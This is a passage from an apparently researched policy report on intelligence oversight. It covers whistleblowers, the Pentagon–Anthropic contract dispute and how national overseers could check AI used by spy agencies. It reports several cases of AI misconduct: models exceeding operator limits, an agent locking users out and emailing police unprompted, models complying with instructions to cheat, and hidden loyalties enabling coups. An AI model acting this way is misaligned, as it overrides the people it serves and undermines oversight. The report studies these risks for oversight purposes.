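Open protest has achieved less. In September 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200 told Israel's prime minister in a public letter that they would no longer take part in operations against Palestinians in the occupied territories. They wrote that the unit collected private details about innocent people that could be used to pressure those people into becoming informants. The army replied that the reservists had not raised these complaints with their commanders, and about 200 other veterans signed a letter against them. The army later dismissed the 43 from reserve duty. The unit had thousands of members, so its work continued without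 them, but the public now had a description of it from people who had done it.

In January 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, and her colleagues received an email in which an NSA official asked for help spying on members of the UN Security Council, whose votes could decide whether the UN would back an invasion of Iraq. She leaked it, and The Observer printed it in March. When GCHQ started questioning staff, she confessed. The invasion went ahead without the vote. The government charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in February 2004, shortly after her lawyers asked to see its legal advice on the war.

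Gun knew about the plan because somebody had to explain it to the linguists. A translation program would have received the recordings without an explanation.

### Snowden and the official channels

Edward Snowden was a contractor at the NSA when he copied the documents that newspapers began publishing in June 2013. He says he first raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA said it had found no complaint from him and released a single email, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a law. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that he had not tried the official channels.

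Whoever is right, those channels offered him little. He could have gone to the NSA's inspector general or to the intelligence committees, but both already knew about the phone-record program, and judges had approved it. A 2012 presidential directive protected intelligence employees from retaliation but did not cover contractors like him. He also knew about Thomas Drake, an NSA manager who had complained to his superiors, to investigators and to congressional staff before he talked to a reporter. In 2010 the government charged Drake with crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison, but later accepted a guilty plea to a misdemeanor.

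The disclosures changed the law. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the phone-record program. No ordinary court could have decided that question while the program was secret. Weeks later Congress passed an act that ended the bulk collection, created the panel of outside advisers and imposed the duty to publish significant rulings, which the government is now accused of breaking.

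Snowden also took many documents about spying on foreign countries, which is the NSA's purpose, and American officials maintain that he helped adversaries hide. He alone decided what to reveal, and nobody could correct him. This is the main argument for official channels, but it is weakened because those channels led to people who had already approved the program.

### Pressure on these checks since 2025

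Insiders have had more reason to keep quiet in the past two years. The analysts whom the administration dismissed after they helped write the assessment on Venezuela had objected in the ordinary way for an analyst, by writing a conclusion that the White House did not like. The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* reports that the cuts also removed longtime officers from top posts, including at the council that writes joint assessments for all the agencies. Jim Himes cites a survey as evidence of wider pressure on the workforce. The public can't read the survey, and Himes belongs to the opposing party, but the law requires the survey, so it was not a partisan exercise.

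The office that coordinates the agencies has also lost many of its people. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence*, the office had four rounds of layoffs under its acting director in the summer of 2026, after earlier cuts under Tulsi Gabbard. Some Democrats agree that the office was too large, and a smaller staff is not necessarily less willing to object, but each round of layoffs lets managers choose who stays.

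Talking to reporters has become riskier too. As part of the administration's investigation into an article about a top-secret military operation abroad, a judge ordered the networking site LinkedIn to hand over records of the journalists' communications over 18 months, during which they had worked on nearly 1,000 stories. On November 10, 2026, an appeals court unanimously held that the order was far too broad because it would expose every confidential source they had contacted on the site. Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* reports that the judges told the lower court to narrow the order but refused to cancel it. The government can still get some of the records, so an official who wants to approach a journalist online can't know in advance whether her communications will be among them.

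### When an operation needs fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove one of the oldest limits on power by doing work that now requires many people's cooperation. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state afterward, and plots have failed because enough of them refused. The paper describes three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI workforces loyal to them personally. Somebody, perhaps at an AI company, could hide such a loyalty inside systems that seem to serve the public. A few people could also have sole access to much better AI than everyone else.

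The paper is mostly about heads of state, generals and the leaders of AI companies, but its argument fits intelligence agencies well because they already limit how many people know about a program. Suppose 200 people know about an illegal program and each has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 87 percent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

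Real colleagues don't decide independently, and 1 in 100 may be far too high an estimate of each person's chance of reporting. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the 200 people have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one report, and the ten people about 1 percent. The FBI's campaign against civil rights and antiwar groups ran for about 15 years before it came to light, after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971. East Germany's secret police had around 91,000 employees in 1989, in a country of 16 million. Mass surveillance used to take a lot of labor, but a government could still find enough people willing to do it.

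The AI systems would replace a check that often failed. The argument also depends on systems that can do nearly all of an agency's work, and there is no public evidence that any agency has them. But the check would weaken even if an agency automated only the jobs whose holders see the whole plan.

Replacing 200 officers with 200 copies of one AI model may also remove differences of conscience, because the copies will mostly respond to the same order in the same way. The whole operation stops if the model refuses, but no copy is likely to dissent if it agrees. An officer can also reword a refused request and try again, and unless the agency keeps the logs, nobody will remember the first refusal the way Comey's colleagues remembered theirs.

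### Do AI models refuse or report wrongdoing?

AISI's September 2026 tests showed GPT-6 Astra exceeding limits its operator had set, but they do not show what a model does when the operator is in the wrong. Several tests from 2025 are relevant to that question, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (November 2025), Agrawal and colleagues gave AI agents ordinary office tasks in invented organizations and left evidence of misconduct in the files. Some agents reported it to outsiders, such as regulators, without being asked. The rate varied widely between model families. Agents reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was complicated or came with a detailed workflow. An intelligence agency would probably give its AI agents complicated tasks and detailed workflows, so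 this result suggests they would rarely report anything.

A month earlier Anthropic had run a similar experiment on 14 models from several companies. The models took into account how serious the harm was and whether the organization's leaders were involved. But some tried to report harmless acts, such as a company releasing clean water into the ocean. A model that makes this mistake would be a dangerous informant in an agency where most of the work looks suspicious out of context.

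*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, September 2025) compared how people and AI models respond to instructions to cheat. Participants could earn money from reported die rolls and told an agent, either a person or an AI model, how to report them. When told to cheat as much as possible, most of the human agents refused and the models mostly complied. The most effective remedy was for the person giving the instructions to forbid cheating explicitly, which doesn't help when that person wants the agent to cheat. Lying about dice for small sums is very different from illegal surveillance, but this is the most direct evidence that replacing people with AI can remove refusals.

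In May 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which users were committing serious fraud and the instructions told its Claude Opus 4 model to act boldly. The model sometimes locked the users out of their computers or emailed the press and the police. Anthropic did not present this as behaviour it wanted, and warned users to be careful with such instructions.

No agency would accept an AI system that might leak secrets to a newspaper, and on a classified network the system could write only to people the agency allowed. Refusal is easier to preserve than reporting. Some researchers want models trained to refuse unlawful orders, but whether a model does so depends on its supplier and its customer. The Pentagon and one of its suppliers fought over this in 2026.

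### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The contract allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that these bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and it can't alter a model or switch it off after delivery. The government's version of Claude gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. An inspector general could presumably ask for the scores.

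In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to use an emergency production law to force it to provide Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

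After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with it. The government issued the formal labels in March under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic won in California, where Lin ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. She noted that a Pentagon official who had called the company an unacceptable risk was still negotiating with it by email two days later and wrote that the two sides were "very close". She also cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, when one of the two labels was still in force.

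Anthropic lost in Washington, where an appeals court voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the supply chain risk label under the other law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and did not doubt the company's good intentions. It also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

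The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in use. The majority relied instead on the company's control of training and updates, and on earlier cases where Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed them (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). In one of these cases, in 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If refusals like these can help get a supplier blacklisted, suppliers have a strong reason to train them out. NSPM-11 adds to that pressure by ordering an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

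On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

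### Is a company's refusal democratic control?

The Pentagon's main objection was about who controls military operations and had little to do with whether Claude was safe. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over those operations, which belong to an elected president and the people he appoints. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, said the issue was who commands, and that this was "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but not that it may keep control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on. Republican congressman John McGuire worried at an April meeting that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because of its own idea of what is moral (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered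 quietly to talk about AI* (2026)).

People who distrust the administration can accept much of this. At the same meeting, the law professor Spencer Overton told members of Congress that voters expected them, not companies, to protect the public. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company could refuse something the country badly needs, or drop its principles when it needs money. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also count AI companies among the possible plotters, so giving suppliers more control over what military systems will do could increase one of the dangers they describe.

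But the Pentagon was free to buy from another company, as Lin emphasized, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Refusing a sale is a much weaker power than a veto, at least while several companies sell comparable models, though it would be closer to a veto if only one did. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts, like Anthropic's terms, rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. It says its role is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

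The phrase "all lawful uses" also sounds more democratic than it is. Congress writes the laws, but government lawyers decide what those laws permit a secret agency to do, as Yoo did in 2001 and 2002. In *FISA*, a Senate speech in April, Wyden (2026) said that several administrations had relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. If so, an agency could use an AI model in a way that most voters and many legislators don't know is lawful. A company's ban does not solve this, because the company can't see how the agency uses its model.

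Refusals like Anthropic's, Comey's and Gun's can delay a decision and sometimes make it public, so that elected officials have to deal with it. They are not democratic control, because nobody elected those who refused. In the same speech, Wyden read out Amodei's warning that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Wyden had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyze bulk data on Americans, and none of them denied it.

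Congress may find it harder to get answers from contractors. On November 20 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House "immediately" when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that officials consider privileged, according to a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The order also covers subcontractors. If a committee questioned a supplier that knew an agency was misusing its model, the supplier would have to tell the White House about the inquiry.

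## Which countries' overseers are best placed to check AI?

On paper, the Netherlands is probably best placed to check AI, because its review committee can search the intelligence services' computer systems and order some operations to stop. Britain comes close, and its overseers seem to have written the most about AI. Some other democracies also send judges or full-time inspectors to look at the files and software themselves, while American overseers mostly learn what agencies and their lawyers choose to report. But neither Dutch nor British overseers have published findings about an AI agent or language model that an intelligence service uses, so any ranking rests on how overseers have handled older technology.

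The table is much simplified and leaves out parliamentary committees. Like committees in the US Congress, they mostly work in private and cannot approve or stop individual operations.

| Country | Approval before surveillance | Direct access to agency systems | Power to bind | Technical staff | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | An independent board checks ministers' decisions, with exceptions for some cyber operations | Yes, at any time | The board, yes. The review committee, only on complaints and some cyber operations | Some | Yearly reports and reports on single subjects |
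| United Kingdom | A judge must approve a minister's warrant | During inspections | Judges can refuse warrants, and a tribunal can quash them | A six-member advisory panel | Yearly report with refusals and errors |
| Germany | Judges approve the foreign service's bulk collection | Yes, for systems the service alone controls | Yes | Some | Little, since reports go mainly to a parliamentary panel |
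| Norway | A court approves searches of stored cable data | Yes | No, but the committee can ask a court to stop cable collection | Some | Yearly report |
| Canada | A retired judge approves some ministerial authorizations | Reviewers can see almost everything | The judge, yes. The review agency, no | Some | Edited decisions and reviews |
| New Zealand | A minister and a former judge for New Zealanders, a minister alone for foreigners | Yes | The former judge, yes. The inspector general, no | Unclear | Yearly report and some reviews |
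| Australia | Mostly ministers | Yes | No | Unclear | Yearly report |
| United States | A court, for single targets or for a set of rules | Inspectors general, yes. The court, no | The court, yes. Inspectors general, no | The court can appoint advisers | Some court opinions, and statistics |

### The European standard for bulk collection

The four European countries in the table are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. On May 25, 2021, the European Court of Human Rights set minimum standards for bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which campaign groups brought after Snowden's leaks, and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, which a Swedish legal foundation brought. The judges ruled that states may intercept communications in bulk only with "end-to-end safeguards", meaning checks at every stage from interception to final use.

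The judges described four stages of interception. An agency first collects traffic from a cable and stores it for a while. Software then searches the traffic for selectors, such as a suspect's email address. Analysts read what the search returns, and the agency keeps, uses and shares the results. The judges held that the intrusion on privacy grows with each stage, so the agency must assess at each one whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate.

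Somebody independent of the government must also approve the operation at the start, knowing its purpose, the cables involved and the kinds of selectors the agency will use. The agency must give internal approval for any selector tied to an identifiable person before using it. Independent overseers must supervise the work, and people must be able to complain afterward to a body that can investigate even if nobody told them they were under surveillance.

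Britain and Sweden both lost at the European Court of Human Rights, for nearly opposite reasons. Under the British law in force before 2016, a minister approved bulk warrants with no independent check, and the applications did not list the kinds of selectors to be used. But the judges thought well of the British tribunal that heard complaints. Sweden already had a court that approved interception in advance, but people who complained afterward got no effective review.

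The four stages may not fit AI well because they are based on software filtering messages and people reading them. If a language model read every message that the selectors returned, an agency could argue that the third stage, examination, had not begun until an analyst opened one. The 2021 judgments don't settle this. The argument would have some trouble, though, since the judges held that even the first, fully automated stage interferes with privacy.

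### Britain's judges and inspectors

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced the law that the European Court of Human Rights ruled against. A minister still issues each interception or hacking warrant, but it normally takes effect only after a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, approves it. Officials call this the "double lock". The commissioner reviews whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether the commissioner would have made the same one.

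The commissioners' office (IPCO) also inspects the agencies and about 600 other public authorities, mostly police forces and councils. According to its most recent yearly report, *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioners considered about 7,200 requests in 2024 that they had the power to refuse, and refused 13. They sought clarification in 93 cases, and most of those applicants supplied it or revised the request. Together, these cases make up under 2 percent of the requests, whereas the FISC changed or refused about 29 percent of applications in 2017. The rates aren't closely comparable, because the British one includes many police warrants. A low rate could mean that applicants prepare carefully because the judge is strict, or that the judge is lenient.

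The office has less money and time than it did. The Home Secretary, who signs MI5's warrants, also sets the office's budget, and cut it by about 4 percent to £15.31 million for 2025–26. In October 2024 the number of commissioners fell from 15 to 13, and the days each works a year from 90 to 80. That reduces their total from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. They receive about seven requests that they can refuse for each day worked, before counting any time spent on inspections. Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, expected no loss of service from this, but warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

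Inspectors don't always get the documents they ask for. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied Leveson some, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the refusal and received the documents in September 2024.

People who think an agency has spied on them unlawfully can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that can hear secret evidence, quash warrants and order agencies to destroy data. It can also have Leveson's inspectors check an agency's account without warning. They once went into a police force's offices, interviewed staff and searched the records to check the force's assurance to the tribunal that it held nothing relevant.

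Parliament's own overseer, the Intelligence and Security Committee, is weaker. It questions the agencies in private and must send its reports to the prime minister before publishing them. Its staff have worked under the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees, and the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) objected that no overseer should be "beholden to" an organization it oversees. That December, the committee reported in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) that its shortage of resources had become "critical".

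The government has since agreed to the larger budget and staff the committee asked for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. It seems less willing to extend the committee's powers. When a member of Parliament asked whether the committee should be able to summon witnesses and penalize officials who mislead it, the Cabinet Office replied that the existing law was designed to give the committee the access it needs.

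### What British overseers have said about AI

American judges depend on government lawyers to tell them about new surveillance software, whereas Leveson's office has written its own definition of the AI it will inspect. The definition covers systems that operate autonomously, adapt to new information or generate text, images or predictions. It applies to AI that helps write warrant applications, carries out surveillance, analyzes the results or manages their deletion, including AI features inside ordinary office software. An assistant that only reorders an analyst's messages would probably count.

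Inspectors now use this definition when they visit, but the office has not reported what they found. It promised an update in its report for 2025. The report for 2024 came out in December 2025, so the public may not learn about an AI system until a year or more after inspectors see it. By then, the agency may have replaced it.

Six technology advisers help the office. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes them as academics, former spies and technical experts, led by the computer scientist Muffy Calder. In 2024 some of them joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service, MI6. In 2025 the advisers published a list of questions, organized by the stages of an AI model's life, for judging whether its use is proportionate. According to UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers*, an agency should ask before building a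 model, for example, whether it needs AI at all and what its policy is for retraining and testing. During development, it should ask how sensitive the training data is and how much of it people will inspect. The list guides officials but does not bind them.

The office has also disagreed with the government about training data. A 2024 law relaxed the rules for large datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. In a draft code, the government suggested that an agency's purpose, such as building and testing machine-learning models, could help put a dataset in that category. Leveson's office agreed that the purpose matters, but said that training a model might count against this, depending on what the model is for.

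The same law lets agencies, with a warrant, search large datasets that other organizations hold. The office warned that auditing these searches may often be technically impossible, or undesirable because agencies do not want to leave a trail showing whom they looked up. If an AI agent ran such searches, the agency using it might have the only record of them.

### How MI5 misled its overseers

Britain's system failed badly in a case that did not involve AI. In 2020 Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, was investigating a violent neo-Nazi, whom the courts call X. X was also an MI5 agent. MI5's head of communications told De Simone this in a series of phone calls, hoping to persuade him to leave X out of a broadcast. In January 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from naming X. A senior MI5 officer falsely testified that MI5 had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying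 who its agents are. The officer spoke without direct knowledge of the calls, and did not tell the court this.

Leveson's inspectors reached the right conclusion early on from MI5's records on X. In February 2023 they sent MI5 a draft report that called the decision to tell the BBC "extraordinary". MI5 denied telling the BBC. In December 2023 Leveson replied that the records still supported his inspectors, and MI5 repeated its denial in more detail. In March 2024 he accepted MI5's account, and the final report left out the finding.

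The mistake then affected another overseer, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. A former partner of X, whom the courts call Beth, was suing MI5 there for failing to protect her from him. According to the tribunal's *Beth v Security Service* (2025), the lawyer who assists the tribunal had seen the correspondence about the draft report but felt unable to question the commissioner's final conclusion. Beth's own lawyers might have challenged that conclusion, but the rules on secret evidence prevented them from seeing the correspondence. In June 2024 the tribunal ruled that MI5 could keep refusing to confirm whether X was its agent.

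De Simone had kept notes and recordings of the calls. MI5's lawyers listened to the recordings in December 2024, and the following month MI5 admitted that its evidence was false. In *HM Attorney General v BBC; R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025), the Divisional Court found that MI5 had misled the High Court, the tribunal, the commissioner and the security-cleared lawyers who had represented the BBC's interests in secret hearings. MI5's own inquiries had blamed a series of mistakes and found no deliberate attempt to mislead, but the judges held that those inquiries were too flawed to rely on.

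An independent investigation by Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, reached a harsher conclusion in July 2026. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarizes his findings that the officer who made the calls knew throughout what he had done, that others at MI5 knew but let the false account stand, and that MI5's file on X contained evidence that should have prompted questions. LBC's *Britain’s top spy chief should face contempt proceedings* quotes Goldring's finding that the officer's lies "formed the foundation" of what MI5 told the courts. In November the High Court decided that prosecuting MI5 or its staff for contempt of court would not be in the public interest, but it left open a criminal case if the police find enough evidence (Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026)).

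The tribunal threw out its own ruling, an outside judge investigated, and MI5 has started reforms that Leveson's inspectors will check. MI5's defenders can say that the system corrected itself, but the correction depended on a journalist who had recorded his calls, which very few people who deal with an intelligence service will have done.

The inspectors had found the right answer in the records but gave it up because officials insisted otherwise. An official describing an AI system would often be repeating what others had told him, as the officer who gave the false evidence was. The High Court now wants agency witnesses to name the people their information came from and explain what checks anyone made. Judges could extend that to AI by asking which log a statement relies on and who tested it, though no court has yet done so.

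### The Netherlands

The Netherlands has two expert overseers for its civilian and military intelligence services. Since 2018 an approval board, the TIB, has checked most ministerial permissions for hacking and interception before the services can use them. Two of its three members must have been judges. One of the first three members, Ronald Prins, had co-founded a cybersecurity company. The board can ask for more information or a presentation, and its refusal binds the minister. According to its annual report, it assessed 4,445 requests in 2024, about 17 per working day, and a higher number in 2025.

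The second overseer is a review committee, the CTIVD, which checks how the services use their permissions. Its staff can search the services' systems directly, so they don't depend on officials to select files. It has used this access to examine automated work. In a 2022 report on software for searching open sources, it found that commercial tools reached far more personal data than an ordinary web search, and that the law's safeguards did not suit them.

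Dutch law also bars the services from taking measures against a person solely because of an automated analysis. This protects the person under suspicion, whereas a similar American rule, which NSPM-11 repealed, protected the reader of the report by requiring a warning on circulated analysis based only on AI.

The committee's general findings are advisory. After it examined how the services process bulk datasets, ministers accepted most of its recommendations in whole or in part, according to their letter to parliament, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*. The division that hears complaints has more power. In 2022 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained about five bulk datasets, mostly about people the services had no interest in, and the division ordered the services to delete the datasets.

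A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 changed this balance for investigations of countries with offensive hacking programs, such as Russia and China. The services had complained that targets switched servers faster than the approval board could decide. Under the law, the services can follow a target to a new server without going back to the board. In exchange, the review committee watches these operations as they happen and can order the services to stop or to destroy what they collected. Ministers can appeal both bodies' decisions to the country's highest administrative court.

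This law suits AI agents better than the American rules do, though nobody wrote it with them in mind. In the imaginary case of the CIA agent that broke into the accounting firm in Portugal, Congress would at best have received a notice afterward. An overseer following the operation through the service's own systems might have seen the break-in the same day and ordered the agent out. The overseer would still need people awake and skilled enough to notice the break-in.

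Staffing may be the CTIVD's weak point. It called 2024 a turbulent year with many staff changes. Its *Jaarverslag 2025* reports new members in both divisions, a new director and many new staff in 2025. New staff may bring new skills, but they have to learn two services' systems from scratch. The law is due to expire in 2028, and the government has begun preparing a permanent replacement.

### Germany

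Germany rebuilt its oversight because its highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, ordered it to. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders had challenged the law under which the foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepted communications between foreigners abroad. On May 19, 2020, the court ruled that the German state must respect basic rights wherever it acts, so a journalist in another country can invoke the privacy of communications against the BND. American law gives foreigners abroad less protection.

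The court allowed bulk interception to continue, but with tighter limits and continuous independent control. It wanted one body that works like a court and can make binding decisions, and another that can check any part of the process on its own initiative. Both needed their own budget and staff. The court also thought legislators might have to regulate the use of algorithms, so that independent overseers could in principle retrace what the algorithms did. The ruling came more than two years before ChatGPT and is still one of the clearest statements by a high court about what overseers of automated surveillance need.

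Parliament responded by creating the Independent Control Council, which began work in January 2022. Six judges from the federal courts approve the BND's bulk collection and its hacking abroad before either begins. The council's administrative branch then checks the BND's work and can enter its offices and use its computer systems.

This access covers systems that the BND alone controls. If the BND ran an AI model on a contractor's servers, lawyers could argue about whether the council had a right to inspect it. Perhaps only the model's maker could explain how it works. The council reports to a small parliamentary panel, and the public learns little about individual checks.

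### Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Norway

Canada separates approval from review. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve ministers' authorizations for much of the electronic spying agency's work, and publishes edited versions of the decisions. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can then follow an issue across every department, which helps when agencies share data or software. The review agency can see nearly everything except cabinet secrets, but it can only recommend changes. In 2026 it was reviewing how Canadian security agencies use and govern AI. If it publishes the results, they could be the first detailed public account of this kind.

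In Australia, ministers approve most intelligence warrants. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can enter offices, demand documents and compel testimony, but can't order an agency to stop. New Zealand has a similar inspector general, and a former judge and the minister must both approve warrants aimed at New Zealanders. Foreigners get less protection there than under the German ruling.

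Norway's parliament appoints an oversight committee of people who are not serving legislators, and the committee's staff can search the services' systems directly. When Norway introduced bulk collection from cables, it required a court to approve searches of the stored data. The committee cannot issue orders itself, but it can quickly seek them by asking that court to stop the collection and have data deleted.

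### AI laws that leave intelligence agencies out

The two main European agreements on AI add little to this oversight. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. A model built only for intelligence services therefore needs no testing under the act. But if a company sells the same face-recognition system to a police force and an intelligence service, the rules apply to the police version, and the intelligence service may benefit from tests the company had to do anyway.

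The Council of Europe, the organization behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defense.

Besides secrecy, these exclusions exist because EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and because governments would probably not have signed a convention that let outsiders inspect their spies' software. The Strasbourg rules on bulk interception still apply, whatever technology an agency uses. But those rules have no specific requirements for testing models, keeping their versions or recording what AI agents do, so national overseers have to work that out for themselves.

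### Which powers would help with AI?

Direct access to systems is probably the most useful power. Inspectors who can search a service's computers could compare an AI agent's log with the report it wrote, or give a model the same case twice with one fact changed. The MI5 case supports part of this, because inspectors found the truth by reading the records. The rest is inference, since no overseer has publicly described such a test. The usefulness of access also depends on details that the older laws don't mention, such as whether it covers the model, its instructions and systems on a supplier's servers.

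The power to stop a running operation would probably matter more for AI agents than prior approval, because an agent chooses many of its steps after a judge has approved the target. Prior approval still helps where the agency's choice is fixed at the start, such as which cable to tap or what data to train a model on. The Dutch and Norwegian arrangements offer two ways to stop an operation quickly, but neither country has shown publicly how well its arrangement would work against software that acts within minutes.

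Technical staff are harder to compare because overseers publish few details about them. Britain's six advisers can't examine every model that 600 authorities might use. A larger staff would also need the confidence to stand by its findings. Leveson's inspectors had both access and skill in the X case. A simple rule that overseers won't withdraw a finding based on records unless the agency produces better records might have helped them more than additional powers.

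These oversight systems might not work as well in a much larger country. The Dutch services together employ a few thousand people, so a small committee can get to know the systems they use. The United States has eighteen intelligence agencies, and a single review body would struggle to know all their systems that well. Congress could start with one agency, or with one kind of system, such as AI agents that search Section 702 data.

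## Can agencies avoid national oversight by sharing with foreign partners?

Liaison sharing, the exchange of intelligence between the services of different countries, can put information beyond the reach of any single overseer, because each overseer sees at most its own country's side. Even an inspector who can search every computer in one country's service has no right to enter a foreign one. The published cases contain little evidence that agencies have avoided oversight this way on purpose, but they do reveal secret rules, weak filters, and a parliament that could not find out whom its own foreign service had been helping to spy on.

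### How liaison sharing works

The closest partnership is the Five Eyes: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Reuters' *What is the 'Five Eyes' intelligence-sharing alliance?* (2025) describes a presumption that members share intercepted communications. The British and American part rests on a March 1946 agreement that stayed top secret until 2010. Services have good reasons to share. Charles Farr, a senior Home Office official, told a British tribunal that no government was likely to get all the intelligence it needs alone.

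Sharing can weaken oversight in three ways. An agency can receive material it could not lawfully have collected. It can open its own data to a partner, whose analysts answer to different overseers. Or two services can collect data jointly, with one running the equipment and the other choosing what to look for.

Intelligence sharing is harder to check because of originator control, a rule that bars a service from passing on a partner's information without the partner's consent, even to its own overseers. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a service that risked an informant's life for a report wants a say in who reads it. It can also restrict governments. When the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, France offered to continue its own but said Five Eyes constraints might make that difficult for Britain.

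### British access to American intercepts

An email between two people in Britain may travel through the United States. If the NSA collects it there and gives GCHQ a copy, GCHQ has the email without having intercepted it. After Edward Snowden's leaks, Privacy International, Liberty, Amnesty International and other groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Both sides agreed that the law on interception warrants did not cover messages received from the NSA in this way.

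The Investigatory Powers Tribunal heard *Liberty/Privacy No 2* (2014) on assumed facts, because the government would neither confirm nor deny most of what Snowden had revealed. The tribunal then held a closed hearing without the groups that had brought the case, and the government agreed to publish some of its internal rules. The tribunal found the arrangements lawful, except that it wanted one more safeguard for a type of request that no agency had yet made.

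British rules allowed an agency to ask a foreign government for raw intercepts if the agency already had a warrant covering the target and could not get the messages under that warrant itself. If the agency had no warrant, a minister had to decide on the request personally, and the request could not amount to "deliberate circumvention" of British law. The agencies also had to protect foreign material as they protected their own intercepts.

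In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal held in *Liberty & Others v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* that the arrangements had breached human rights law until December 2014, because the public could not have known what the rules were before these disclosures. It was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in fifteen years, according to Bernal's *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*. Simonsen's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law* (2015) called it a "hollow victory". The ruling faulted only the secrecy of the rules, so GCHQ could continue as before, but without the case the public would not have known the rules.

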